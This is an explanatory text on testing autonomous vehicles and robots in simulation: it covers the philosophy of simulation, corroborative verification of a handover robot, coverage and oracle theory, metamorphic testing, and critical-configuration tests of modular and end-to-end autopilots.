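Philosophers disagree about whether running a simulation is a kind of experiment. Francesco Guala argued in *Models, Simulations, and Experiments* (2002) that an experiment involves the same material causes as the system it studies, while a simulation resembles that system only in form. For example, steel in a physical crash test crumples for the same reasons it does on the road, whereas a simulated test calculates the crumpling from equations about steel.

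Mary Morgan concluded from this in *Experiments versus Models* (2005) that a model can surprise its builders, because they may not have foreseen everything that follows from their assumptions, but an experiment can also confound researchers by producing something their theory cannot explain. She therefore thought that experiments generally support stronger conclusions about the world than models do.

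Wendy Parker replied in *Does Matter Really Matter?* (2009) that a simulation study is an experiment on a physical object, the programmed computer. Parker argued that two systems need to be similar in the respects relevant to the question, and that sharing a material is only one kind of similarity. For example, a computer model is far more useful for forecasting tomorrow's weather than a tank of real air and water. Eric Winsberg argued in *A Tale of Two Methods* (2009) that the difference between simulation and experiment lies in how researchers justify applying a result to the world. People who run simulations rely on their knowledge of how to build good models of the target.

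A simulated test of an autopilot is partly an experiment and partly a simulation. The autopilot is usually the same software that will drive the car, so the test is an experiment on that software even by Guala's standard, but the tyres, the rain and the other drivers are models. A run can therefore be strong evidence about how the software responds to certain inputs but weak evidence about whether the car would have stopped. Parker's criterion of relevant similarity seems the most useful here, because engineers can apply it separately to each part of the set-up.

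Comparing a simulator's output with reality helps justify the modelled parts, but it cannot prove them correct. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued this about models of the earth in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). By "verification" they meant showing that a model is true of the world, which is much harder than proving that it has a particular property. They held that this is impossible for an open system, one whose behaviour depends on conditions that nobody fully knows. Agreement with observations can only *confirm* a model to a greater or lesser degree, because several errors may cancel or a different model may match equally well.

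Road traffic is an open system too, and errors in a simulated car can cancel out. Suppose a real car starts to brake after 0.5 seconds and slows at 6 metres per second squared, while its simulated copy starts after 0.7 seconds and slows at 7.25. Both stop from 50 km/h in 23 metres, so a test at that speed shows no difference. From 100 km/h, the real car needs 78 metres and the copy only 73. A test at the higher speed exposes the error but may miss others.

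### Simulated crashes and simulated successes

When a car crashes in simulation, at least one of the autopilot, the simulator and the rule that labelled the run a crash is faulty. The crash alone does not show that the real car would crash, but engineers can replay the run and look for the cause in the inputs and commands. If the autopilot ordered full throttle in response to readings that real sensors could produce, they have found a real defect, even if the simulated tyres are crude. If the car braked correctly and then slid for 200 metres on dry tarmac, they should suspect the simulator first. In doubtful cases, they can repeat the situation on a test track.

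A simulated success is harder to interpret because there is no particular event to investigate. By Mayo's standard, it supports a claim about the real car only if the simulation would probably have shown a failure had the real car been unsafe. If the simulator doesn't model how rain scatters light from headlamps, the autopilot will never fail for that reason in simulation, even in a million runs. Engineers lose some time to a false crash, but they may not notice a false success until the system is in use. Researchers can measure how often simulated and physical results differ, but only for situations they have tried both ways.

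### Proof, simulation and physical trials together

Engineers can test whether methods agree by checking the same requirement with proof, simulation and physical trials. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) calls this *corroborative* verification and validation. The proof covers every state of a simplified model, the simulation samples a more detailed model, and the trials use the real robot but are slow and costly. When the results disagree, the team looks for a mistake in a model, the wording of a requirement or a tool, corrects it and compares again.

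They tried this on BERT 2, a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a part, holds it out and lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed for use in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

The methods gave different results at first. Almost 100% of handovers succeeded in the formal model, but only 80 out of 100 did in simulation, because the robot kept dropping the part, which nobody had allowed for in the formal model. The researchers then had the real robot grasp and carry the part 100 times, and it dropped it three times. So dropping the part was a real problem, but much less common than in simulation. Finally, ten volunteers attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the part twice, failed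 to sense the person's pull seven times and failed to locate the person's hand three times.

The researchers used these results to correct both models. In the simulator, they replaced placeholder values for the robot and the part, made the tracking system sometimes lose the part, and let the simulated person pull more gently. The new success rate was 87.8% (439 of 500 runs).

The formal model was harder to correct. When the researchers entered the measured sensor error rates, the model's success rate stayed at almost 100%, because the modelled robot could keep taking new readings for up to 100 seconds until all its sensors gave the right answer. Since the measured rates described whole handovers rather than single readings, the researchers then allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, and the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped parts and a rare software failure lowered it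 to 88.0%.

This final agreement is less impressive than it looks. The formal model's answer is just the product of four success rates, for sensing the pull, locating the hand, holding the part and running the software:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

Three of these rates come from the volunteers' handovers, so the product was bound to be close to 88%. The simulator's result is not independent either, because the researchers tuned the simulator to the same data. Webster and colleagues report an average of 87.9% ± 0.1%, but that margin measures only how closely the three figures match. For 88 successes in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 93%, even before allowing for differences between volunteers. The researchers could have checked the models more fairly by tuning them on five volunteers and then predicting the results for the other five.

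The interval excludes 95%, so the trials alone are enough to show that the robot is not ready for the factory. The main benefit of the method came from the disagreements, including several over other requirements:

- In one of the 500 simulated runs, the control software crashed because the motion-planning module did not respond in time. This never happened in the physical trials. The researchers could not tell whether it would happen on the real robot, since the simulation may have overloaded the computer.
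- The robot was supposed to hand over the part whenever the person was ready. It failed to do so in 10 of 98 physical trials but in none of 446 simulated ones. The program that judged the simulation counted people as ready only when the sensors indicated it, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.
- The robot's hand had to stay below 250 millimetres per second when within 10 centimetres of the person. It did so in all 90 trials that yielded a verdict. The simulation did not test this at all, because the simulated robot never came that close.
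- The robot sometimes started too fast, in 20 of 98 physical trials and 63 of 500 simulated ones. The formal model contained no speeds, so the researchers could not even state this requirement in it.

Such comparisons are most informative when the methods do not share data or assumptions. Webster and colleagues cite a robot navigation project in which Kirwan and colleagues (2013) built the simulator and the formal model separately for this reason. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2025) extends the corroborative method to groups of robots that store and fetch coats in a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 people. Its formal models use data from the simulations, which makes the two easier to compare, but an unrealistic simulated robot would distort both.

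Chance and colleagues warn that even consistent evidence from diverse methods may not be enough for systems that work in very varied conditions, and they recommend continuing to check them while they are in use. For BERT 2, that would mean recording handovers to people who, unlike the ten volunteers, had not practised until they succeeded three times in a row.

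## The parts of a test method: test cases, oracle, coverage and score

Webster and colleagues could count BERT 2's successful handovers because they had already defined a handover and what made one successful. In 2023, Sifakis set out what any test method has to define in this way. The framework has only a few parts, and for autopilots most of the difficulty lies in measuring how much the tests have explored.

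### A system in its context

Sifakis writes the behaviour of a system under test as

*y* = *C*[*S*](*x*)

where *S* is the system, *C* is the context in which it runs, *x* is the test case and *y* is the resulting run. At the yield sign, *S* might be Apollo, and *C* would include the road layout, the simulated tyres and the way other drivers behave. A verdict therefore applies to *S* and *C* together. Engineers who change the tarmac from dry to wet have changed *C*, and they need to run the tests again even though the autopilot is the same.

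A test-case generator supplies values of *x*, and an oracle, which can be a program or a person, decides whether the property *P*(*x*, *y*) holds. The property can therefore depend only on what the oracle can observe.

Sifakis devised the framework partly to compare systems. One system can replace another at a task if it succeeds in every test case in which the other does. This standard is so strict that an autopilot could halve the number of crashes and still fail by hitting one cyclist whom a human driver would have avoided.

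The equation also assumes that a test case has only one possible run, which is not always true. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports that the Carla simulator can produce different sensor data for the same state. The researchers therefore ran each test case five times and recorded how often each verdict occurred. If a case passes four times and fails once, *P* has no single value for it. For a safety property, engineers should count such a case as a failure, because one failed run refutes the property.

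### How an oracle checks a traffic rule

Li and Wang (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, worked with Sifakis and others to turn six traffic rules for junctions into formulas of temporal logic. One rule is that two vehicles must not be in the crossing zone at once:

∀*a* ∀*a′* □ [(*a*@*j* ∧ *a* ≠ *a′*) → ¬ *a′*@*j*]

Here *a* and *a′* stand for any vehicles, *a*@*j* means that *a* is in junction *j*, and □ means "at every moment of the run". The formula means that two vehicles are never in the junction at the same time.

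A program cannot check "any vehicle" directly, so the oracle replaces the phrase with the vehicles that are present. With four cars, the formula becomes six statements, one for each pair, such as "at every moment, cars 1 and 2 are not both in the junction". The oracle then fills in whatever stays fixed during the run, such as the positions of the signs. It converts the rest into a finite-state machine, a simple program that reads the run one state at a time.

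For this rule, the machine needs only two states. It starts in "no violation so far" and stays there while the junction holds at most one car. When two cars are in the junction at once, it switches to "violated" and never leaves that state. Suppose car 1 is in the junction from 3.1 to 7.4 seconds into the run, and car 2 enters at 7.3. If the simulator records the simulation ten times per second, the machine switches at the 7.3-second record. It could miss an overlap shorter than a tenth of a second, the time a car at 80 km/h takes to travel 2.2 metres.

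Li and Wang's oracle can also return "not applicable". One of their rules gives priority to the car on the right when two cars arrive together, so a run in which no cars arrive together cannot break it. If such runs counted as passes, engineers could raise the success rate by adding tests that never trigger the rule.

An oracle that uses exact logic can still give a verdict that isn't sensible. In these experiments, the simulator let the next car go once the previous one had left a zone smaller than the junction. The oracle measured the junction from entrance to exit, so it counted two cars inside when the simulator's scheduler counted one. The priority rule caused a different problem, because obeying it when four cars arrive together leads to the deadlock that Sifakis and Harel describe. The simulator instead sent the cars through in the order it had created them. The oracle correctly recorded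 a violation, but no system could have obeyed the rule and still got all four cars across.

### What coverage and score have to satisfy

A coverage function, which Sifakis's 2023 paper calls the efficiency function, assigns each set of test cases *T* a number *cov*(*T*) from 0 to 1. For ordinary software, this might be the fraction of the program's lines that the tests execute. A score function *sc*(*T*, *R*) takes the tests and their runs *R* and measures how likely the system is to satisfy *P*. The simplest score is the success rate, though later sections need better ones for rare failures. Sifakis sets three main requirements:

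- *Monotonicity*: if *T*₁ ⊆ *T*₂, then *cov*(*T*₁) ≤ *cov*(*T*₂). Adding tests never lowers coverage.
- *Consistency*: if *t*₁ ≈ *t*₂, then *cov*({*t*₁}) = *cov*({*t*₂}). Test cases that are equivalent for the property count equally.
- *Reproducibility*: if *cov*(*T*₁) = *cov*(*T*₂), then *sc*(*T*₁, *R*₁) ~ *sc*(*T*₂, *R*₂). Sets with equal coverage give similar scores, within a margin that the theory has to supply.

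Reproducibility is the hardest property to achieve. It means that engineers who test equally thoroughly get nearly the same result, even if they pick different tests.

Suppose an autopilot fails only when the approaching car is 9 to 11 metres away. One team tests it at 5, 15 and 25 metres, and another at 5, 10 and 25. If coverage is just the number of tests, the two sets have equal coverage, but the first scores 3/3 and the second 2/3. Equal coverage therefore doesn't give reproducible scores under this measure, and the first team's perfect score is little evidence that the autopilot is safe.

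A finer measure of coverage does not immediately help. Suppose the range of interest is 0 to 30 metres and each test covers the distances within one metre of it. Both teams have then covered 6 of the 30 metres, a coverage of 0.2, but their scores still differ.

The scores come closer together at full coverage. Tests at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 29 metres cover the whole range, include two failures and score 13/15, or 87%. Tests at 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 30 metres also cover the whole range, but include one failure and score 15/16, or 94%. Any set with full coverage will find this defect, because it leaves no gap wider than two metres. But if the autopilot failed only between 9.4 and 9.6 metres, both sets would miss it. So the measure is reliable only if defects are not too narrow, and Parnas's argument about software gives engineers little reason to assume that.

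Engineers can sometimes check such an assumption. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, describe *complete* test suites, which every correct program passes and every faulty program fails. The guarantee depends on hypotheses about the program, such as the maximum number of states it can have. Their example is the controller of an autonomous freight train. Its inputs include continuous quantities such as position, but its only three commands to the engine are accelerate, coast and brake. The method sorts the inputs into a finite number of classes, derives tests from a finite model of the controller, and picks actual values from each class. Engineers can check the hypotheses by examining the source code. If the hypotheses hold, passing the suite proves the controller's logic correct. Sifakis thinks neural networks can currently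 be tested only as *black boxes*, meaning that testers see inputs and outputs but have no usable model of what happens in between.

Sifakis also lists an optional requirement that the coverage of a combined test set should depend only on the coverage of the sets being combined. Even ordinary line coverage fails this. Suppose one test executes the first half of a program and another executes the second half, so each has coverage 0.5. Adding a third test that repeats the first half to the first test leaves coverage at 0.5, but adding it to the second raises coverage to 1. A measure based on the hardest test in a set would meet the requirement, which may be part of the appeal of testing autopilots at the limits of what the vehicle can do.

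### Equivalent test cases and metamorphic testing

Sifakis calls two test cases equivalent if *P* has the same value for both runs. Taken literally, this makes all tests an autopilot passes equivalent, so an easy test with the approaching car at 300 metres would count as much as a demanding one at 110. The definition works better if engineers decide on equivalence before running any tests. Two cases are then equivalent if they differ only in ways that should not matter to the property, such as which way the junction faces.

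If engineers trust a system to treat equivalent cases alike, they can run only one case from each class. Otherwise, they can run several from each class and check whether the verdicts differ, which is a form of *metamorphic testing*. Its main advantage is that engineers don't need to know the right answer. For example, it may be hard to specify exactly how a car should cross a junction, but rotating the whole map by 90 degrees should not make the car crash.

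Li and Wang applied this idea to the vehicle controllers built into the LGSVL simulator. At a four-way junction, each of four cars can turn left, turn right or go straight, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Treating rotations as equivalent leaves 24 classes. For a junction with stop signs, they reported results for two of these classes, each in all four rotations.

When every car started from rest 20 metres from the junction, the simulator broke the rule against having two cars in the junction at once in three of the four rotations of each class. The split was the same when the cars started at 10 metres per second. The failures happened because the simulator's zone was too small. The zone was also off-centre, so in one rotation each car happened to clear the whole junction before the next one entered. Across five starting arrangements, 35 of the 40 verdicts on this rule were failures. The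 failures were enough to reveal a fault, but the few passes showed that it depended on direction.

A central scheduler assigns turns to LGSVL's cars, so this result is weak evidence about autopilots that make their own decisions. Li and colleagues later found similar behaviour in LMDrive, an AI autopilot. When another car was 35 metres from a merging point, LMDrive merged ahead of it. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car should make no difference to a vehicle that merges ahead of both. Waiting is safe, so an oracle that checks only for collisions would have missed the change.

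The required relation between two runs can be looser than equality. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, flew simulated drones from one point to another and back. With an obstacle in the way, they required at least one avoidance manoeuvre in each direction, since an irregular obstacle may require more on one side than on the other. With two drones and no obstacles, they required the flights in both directions to match within 1 metre and 3 seconds. One pair of flights differed by about 7 seconds because a drone was slow to register that it had reached a waypoint. The researchers attributed this to an overloaded system and widened the tolerance to 10 seconds, after which no test failed. They may have been right, but the new tolerance would also hide a 7-second delay caused by a real defect.

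Deciding which changes should matter can also be hard. *AutoMT* (2025), which uses language-model agents to automate metamorphic testing of driving systems, compared its verdicts with people's judgements. The two agreed in 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In 14.8% of cases the method reported a violation that people rejected, and in 19% it missed one that they saw. The people also often disagreed with one another, which may explain part of the mismatch.

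### Why adversarial examples break the framework

Two pictures of a yield sign can differ by a change too small for a person to notice. A human oracle would require the same label for both, so the pictures are equivalent and, by consistency, have the same coverage as tests. If a neural network labels one correctly and the other wrongly, their scores are 1 and 0, so reproducibility fails despite their equal coverage. A finer coverage measure could fix this only by treating the two pictures differently, which would violate consistency.

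Sifakis suggests relaxing the requirement if researchers can find statistical criteria for the root causes of adversarial examples and the factors that make them worse, but the paper does not supply these criteria. A relaxed requirement could let equivalent cases receive different verdicts with some small probability. If engineers add realistic camera noise to 3,000 randomly chosen pictures of signs and the label never changes, they can claim with 95% confidence that such noise changes the label of fewer than 1 in 1,000 such pictures.

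This seems workable for dirt, rain and sensor noise, because engineers can measure how often they occur. It gives little protection against an attacker, who does not pick changes at random. Even if only one change in a billion fools the network, an attacker who can search for it may find it, as the tool α,β-CROWN did for most of the traffic-sign problems.

Knowing why the failures occur would allow a stronger fix. If researchers discovered that a network fails whenever a certain texture covers the edge of the sign, they could put those pictures in a separate class and require equal verdicts only within each class. That would restore the framework, but researchers would have to explain the failures first, whereas to measure an error rate they only have to count them.

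Engineers testing a driving system also have to count errors over whole runs instead of in single pictures. A car that photographs a sign ten times a second can recover from one mistake, but not from a smear of mud that spoils every picture.

### Coverage measures for driving

In 2026, Sifakis still saw no meaningful coverage criteria for AI systems, meaning criteria under which more tests, and more varied ones, give correspondingly more confidence. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, likewise finds no objective rule for when engineers can stop generating tests. There are many candidate criteria, though. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements, and Shin discusses several others.

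| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Lines or branches of the program that tests execute | Misses behaviour that a network learned from data |
| Neuron coverage | Artificial neurons that tests activate | No clear link to dangerous situations |
| Situation coverage | Arrangements of vehicles and surroundings at the start | The same start can lead to different runs |
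| Scenario coverage | Kinds of traffic scenario | Ignores the autopilot's internal safeguards |
| Requirements coverage | Requirements that tests check | One easy test may be enough to tick off a requirement |
| Mutation score | Deliberately planted faults that tests detect | Planted faults may not resemble real ones |

Li and colleagues divide coverage of driving into a static part (the road layout and traffic pattern) and a dynamic part (the positions and movements of the vehicles). Random routes can cover the static part poorly. Carla's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so an autopilot could drive a long way in simulation and rarely encounter one.

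For the dynamic part, they propose a ratio that engineers can calculate for simple kinds of conflict between vehicles. The ratio is the share of situations with a safe way through whose outcome engineers can infer from the tests they have run. The inference requires an autopilot that passes easier cases whenever it passes harder ones and that has what Li and colleagues call *determinacy*. A determinate autopilot that completes a manoeuvre safely from one starting point will also complete it safely from any point along the way.

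Tests of eight open autopilots found that none was determinate in acceleration and seven were not determinate in braking either. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test started at 27.5 metres per second than when it started at 30 and the car slowed through 27.5. A successful stop from the higher speed is therefore weak evidence that the car will stop successfully from the lower one. Engineers could calculate the ratio for any of these autopilots, but it would overstate what the tests had established.

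*WM-Cov* (2026) replaces a single number with separate measures of how many of the requested conditions the simulator actually produced, how much of the possible interaction the tests explored, how many valid and distinct failures they found, and how many runs were invalid. If testers ask for heavy rain and the simulator produces drizzle, for example, the report can show the difference. A single coverage figure might even be higher for a simulator that produces implausible events. However, separate measures make two test campaigns harder to compare, since each may do better on a different measure.

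### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Researchers cannot answer this by counting crashes, because many of the crashes may be repeats that reveal nothing new. Li and colleagues examined 330 scenarios from a test generator called DoppelTest, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that should not have affected the autopilot's driving.

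A fairer study would take test sets of equal size but different coverage, run them on systems with known faults, and count the distinct faults that each set finds. Shin points out that driving research lacks a comprehensive public catalogue of real faults like Defects4J, which researchers use for Java programs. Until one exists, there will still be little evidence for preferring one coverage measure to another.

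Shin's alternative is to plant faults. *Mutation testing* makes many slightly faulty copies of a program, called mutants, and checks whether the tests can distinguish them from the original. Shin would alter the messages between an autopilot's modules, for example by deleting a detected car from the perception module's output between the second and third seconds of a run. This comes close to measuring severity in Mayo's sense, because it checks whether the tests would have exposed an error if there had been one.

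Under this proposal, a test detects a fault weakly if the fault changes the steering or throttle but not the safety outcome. It detects the fault strongly if the fault causes a safety violation that the original autopilot avoided. Deleting a car 300 metres from the yield sign might change the throttle slightly, while deleting one at 110 metres could cause a crash. Shin would call a test set adequate only if it strongly detects every fault it can detect weakly. That may be too strict. A well-designed autopilot might notice the missing car a moment later and brake a little harder, so that no test could make the fault cause a crash. The test set would then count as inadequate only because the autopilot recovers from the fault.

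Shin presents the method as a plan and reports no experiments. The method relies on the assumption that tests which catch simple planted faults also catch complicated real ones. Experiments support this for ordinary software, but Shin says researchers still need to check it for driving systems.

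## Choosing test cases at the edge of what the vehicle can do

Since nobody can yet say how much of driving a set of tests has covered, Li and colleagues try to learn more from each test. Their method, *critical configuration testing*, starts the ego vehicle where a safe action exists but leaves little or no margin. At the yield sign, for example, they place the approaching car near the distance at which crossing first becomes safe. An autopilot that misjudges the other car's speed or its own acceleration is most likely to fail there. They tested four conventional autopilots this way in 2024 and found defects in all of them. In 2025 they tested four in which a neural network does most of the driving, and compared the results with those of a widely used benchmark.

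### From whole routes to a few situations

Li and colleagues argue that an autopilot faces only a few kinds of problem on a drive across a city, even though the drive can involve thousands of vehicles. It follows a road, merges onto another road or crosses one. They test four manoeuvres: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. They don't test road-following separately because these manoeuvres already include much of it.

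A yield-sign test needs only three vehicles. Besides the ego vehicle, there is one car approaching on the other road and one standing on the ego vehicle's own route, somewhere beyond the junction. These can stand for all traffic only under certain assumptions:

- *Context is local.* What counts as safe at a junction depends on that junction, so a car that handles each type of junction can handle a route made up of them.
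- *Knowledge is local.* An autopilot can react only to what it perceives, so it has to allow for a car just out of view.
- *Responsibility is limited.* The ego vehicle must avoid the nearest vehicle ahead and give way to the first one arriving on a conflicting route. Cars further back have to avoid the car in front of them, so they add nothing to its duties.
- *Hard cases stand for easy ones.* An autopilot that can cross safely when the other car is 80 metres away can also do so when it is 100 metres away. Li and colleagues call this rationality.

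Real autopilots break some of these assumptions. Apollo, for example, sometimes merged in front of a nearby car but waited for one farther away. The method also leaves out pedestrians, and in 2024 Li and colleagues had not yet analysed roundabouts and four-way junctions.

### Where waiting gives way to crossing

To find the critical distances, engineers need three functions that describe how the car moves. *B*(*v*) is the distance it needs to stop from speed *v*. *AT*(*v*, *x*) is the time it takes to cover a distance *x* while accelerating from speed *v*, and *AV*(*v*, *x*) is its speed at the end of that distance.

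Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at speed *v* and is *x* metres from the critical zone, which takes up *c* metres of its route. It can safely wait if it can stop before the zone:

*B*(*v*) ≤ *x*

If it crosses instead, it has to travel *x* + *c* metres to get clear. Li and colleagues assume the worst about the other car, which approaches at the speed limit *V* and never slows down. That car must start far enough away, at a distance *d*, that it has not reached the zone by the time the ego vehicle leaves:

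*V* · *AT*(*v*, *x* + *c*) ≤ *d*

The ego vehicle leaves the zone at some speed and may find a stationary car ahead. It needs enough free road, *f*, to stop behind that car:

*B*(*AV*(*v*, *x* + *c*)) ≤ *f*

For example, an ego vehicle starts at rest and must travel 25 metres to clear a zone that another car is approaching at 15 metres per second. The ego vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 5. After *t* seconds, it has covered ½ · 2 · *t*² = *t*² metres, so it needs 5 seconds to clear the zone. The other car travels 75 metres in that time, so it must start at least 75 metres away. The ego vehicle leaves the zone at 10 metres per second and needs 10² / (2 · 5) = 10 metres to stop, so there must be at least 10 metres of free road beyond the zone. A tester would try values just above and below 75 and 10 metres.

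These conditions guarantee a safe crossing at full acceleration, but a gentler crossing may be safe with less free road. If the ego vehicle stops accelerating at 7 metres per second, it needs only about 5 metres of free road at the exit. The crossing then takes 5.3 seconds, so the other car must be 80 metres away instead of 75. The oracle's verdict therefore depends on what happened in the run, and an autopilot doesn't fail merely for crossing below one of the calculated limits.

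If the roads merge, the other car ends up behind the ego vehicle and also needs room to brake. Li and colleagues therefore add its stopping distance, which in the example is 22.5 metres if it also brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The other car must then start at least 97.5 metres away. The policy that Bozga and Sifakis proved safe uses this larger distance for crossings as well. If the other car is 85 metres away at a crossing, the ego vehicle would wait under their policy, although the test conditions allow it to cross.

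At traffic lights, the limit comes from the lights instead of an approaching car. In the experiments, the light stays yellow for 3 seconds, then all lights are red for 2 seconds. The ego vehicle must enter before its light turns red and leave before a side light turns green. The car in the example starts at the edge of the zone as the light turns yellow and leaves the zone exactly 5 seconds later. Apollo needs more than 5 seconds to clear a 24-metre zone from rest, so it should stay where it is.

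### Why every test needs a safe way out

Suppose a test starts the example car 6 metres from the junction at 10 metres per second, as another car is about to enter. The example car needs 10 metres to stop, so it will end up in the junction even with perfect braking, and a crash would not be evidence against the autopilot.

Li and colleagues therefore require test cases to be *potentially safe*, meaning the ego vehicle has at least one safe course of action. They start the vehicle exactly one stopping distance from the conflict, so it can wait even when crossing would be dangerous. In merging and lane-change tests, they also exclude arrangements in which the approaching car could not stop behind the stationary one. Every moving car runs the autopilot under test, so if the approaching car hits the ego vehicle, the crash still counts against that autopilot.

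The guarantee depends on accurate stopping distances. The researchers calculated these for Apollo, Autoware and LGSVL from the formulas that define their braking and acceleration. For the other autopilots, they placed an obstacle in front of a moving car and increased the gap until the car stopped in time. The distance measured this way depends on both the brakes and the autopilot. Suppose the brakes could stop a car in 10 metres, but its autopilot reacts late and needs 15. The tests would then start the car 15 metres from the junction, and the autopilot's slow reaction might never cause a failure.

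Unrealistic cars also make the tests too easy. Li and colleagues warn that some autopilots assume excessive acceleration or braking, which limits the value of their results. In the 2025 tests, a car driven by the autopilot MILE reached 4.9 metres per second within 0.9 seconds of starting, an average acceleration of 5.4 metres per second squared, while Apollo never exceeds 2.

### Four modular autopilots

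A *modular* autopilot has separate components for tasks such as perception, planning and control. Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They found 3,962 defects in 14,506 test cases, a rate of 27%. The table gives the share of test cases with a defect.

| Autopilot | Merging | Changing lanes | Yield sign | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
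| Apollo | 0.8% | 33% | 55% | 28% |
| Autoware | 18% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Carla | 9% | 18% | 47% | 0% |
| LGSVL | 32% | 10% | 58% | 100% |

"Defect" covers crashes, software failures, blocked roads and broken traffic rules. At the yield sign, half of all test cases revealed a defect, but only 6% ended in a crash. Most of the other defects were broken traffic rules, such as two cars being in the critical zone at once. When Apollo changed lanes, the most common defect was a software failure, which happened in 667 of 2,688 test cases.

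These percentages come from deliberately hard test cases that nobody has weighted by how often such situations arise on real roads, so they are not failure rates for ordinary driving. The generator also adds test cases wherever the outcome changes between neighbouring distances, so Apollo's erratic lane changes led to seven times as many test cases as Autoware's, which all ended the same way.

Zero defects doesn't mean an autopilot drove well, either. Autoware had no lane-change defects because it never changed lanes. Carla's autopilot had none at traffic lights, but it stopped every time it arrived at 10 metres per second or more, even though it could have crossed safely if the road beyond was clear. LGSVL, by contrast, set off on green, braked when the light turned yellow one simulation step later, and stopped inside the junction.

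Apollo's merging results best show what the method can find. Apollo crashed in 8 of 1,002 test cases, and in all eight it started from rest with the approaching car 90 metres away. It waited when that car was 85 metres away, and at 95 metres it merged safely unless a stationary car was blocking the merging point. At 90 metres, if the road ahead was clear for at least 90 metres, Apollo set off just as the other car arrived and drove into the other car's side. An engineer who picked distances at random up to 320 metres would pick one between 85 and 95 about once in 32 tries. Apollo waited at 80 metres and merged at 120, so the generator tried distances in between and found the defect.

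Apollo was also an exception to the rule that results in hard cases carry over to easier ones. When it approached the merging point at 15 metres per second with plenty of free road ahead, it merged in front of a car that started 70 to 85 metres away, waited for one that started 90 to 155 metres away, and merged again when the distance was 160 metres. This was partly because of the other car, which Apollo was also driving. That car had time to shift sideways within its lane and pass first if it started at least 90 metres away, but stopped and let the ego vehicle go if it started closer. Engineers who had tested only the shorter distances might have concluded that Apollo would merge at all the longer ones.

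Li and colleagues changed how Autoware schedules its modules, switched off an option that lets Apollo run several tasks at once, and fixed the random settings of the other two, so the same test case gives the same result every time. However, the tests could miss a crash that happens only when one module runs slightly late.

### Four end-to-end autopilots

An *end-to-end* autopilot uses a neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering and speed commands, or into a path for a simple controller to follow. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* applies the same method to MILE, InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive. InterFuser adds a conventional safety module that can adjust the planned speed, and LMDrive is built on a large language model. The four autopilots have top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h, and the researchers warn that such low speeds can hide flaws that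 appear only at higher speeds.

MILE's merging errors were the most regular. Starting from rest with free road ahead, it waited when the approaching car was up to 7.5 metres away and merged without a crash when the car was 12.5 metres or more away. At 10 metres it hit the other car in all five runs, whether the next stationary car was 40 or 520 metres ahead. These crashes were MILE's fault because it could have waited safely.

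MILE's successes from 12.5 metres upward are limited evidence that it merges safely, because in merging tests the oracle checks only for crashes and for cars that leave the road or their planned route. If MILE had forced a driver with priority to brake hard, the run would still have counted as a safe merge.

InterFuser was much less predictable. In one merging test case, five runs produced two safe merges, one safe wait and two crashes. With the approaching car 15 metres away, Transfuser merged safely when the next stationary car was 400 or 480 metres ahead, but every run unexpectedly ended in a crash when the stationary car was 440 metres ahead. These crashes happened after the merge, when the car behind, also driven by Transfuser, failed to keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle.

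Three of the four modular autopilots sometimes waited safely at the yield sign, but the other four autopilots never did. LMDrive often turned right when its route went straight ahead, and sometimes ended up on the pavement. LMDrive and MILE also failed to change lanes to avoid a stationary car, even when the road was otherwise empty. Transfuser could change lanes only if the car was at least 45 metres ahead.

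The traffic-light tests exposed a weakness in the method. In 28 of the 30 test cases, InterFuser drove through safely on every run. Each of these cases began as the light turned from green to yellow, at a point where InterFuser could usually clear the junction in time. An autopilot that ignored traffic lights would have got the same results as one that judged the timing perfectly. When the researchers then showed InterFuser a red light, it drove straight through, as did MILE and LMDrive. The original tests were hard tests of timing, but in Mayo's terms they were not severe tests for the error of ignoring traffic lights.

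The researchers conclude that the two kinds of autopilot fail about equally often in critical situations, but that the end-to-end ones also make more basic mistakes, such as driving off the road. The comparison is slightly unfair to both. In the 2024 experiments, the modular autopilots received the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so the tests did not challenge their perception. The end-to-end autopilots had to work from simulated sensor data, but they faced slower traffic than the modular ones, most of whose tests had a speed limit of 80 km/h.

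### The CARLA Leaderboard

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public benchmark that runs on the Carla simulator and scores whole drives. Version 1.0, which the 2025 study used, fills the map with 100 to 200 other vehicles and triggers special hazards along the route, such as a pedestrian stepping out. The score for a drive is

route completion × penalty factors

Each incident multiplies the score by a fixed factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs two red lights scores

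90 × 0.60 × 0.70² ≈ 26

A car that drives perfectly for 30% of its route and then stops moving scores 30. A single score can therefore rank a useless car above or below a dangerous one, and a reader can't tell from the score which fault a car has.

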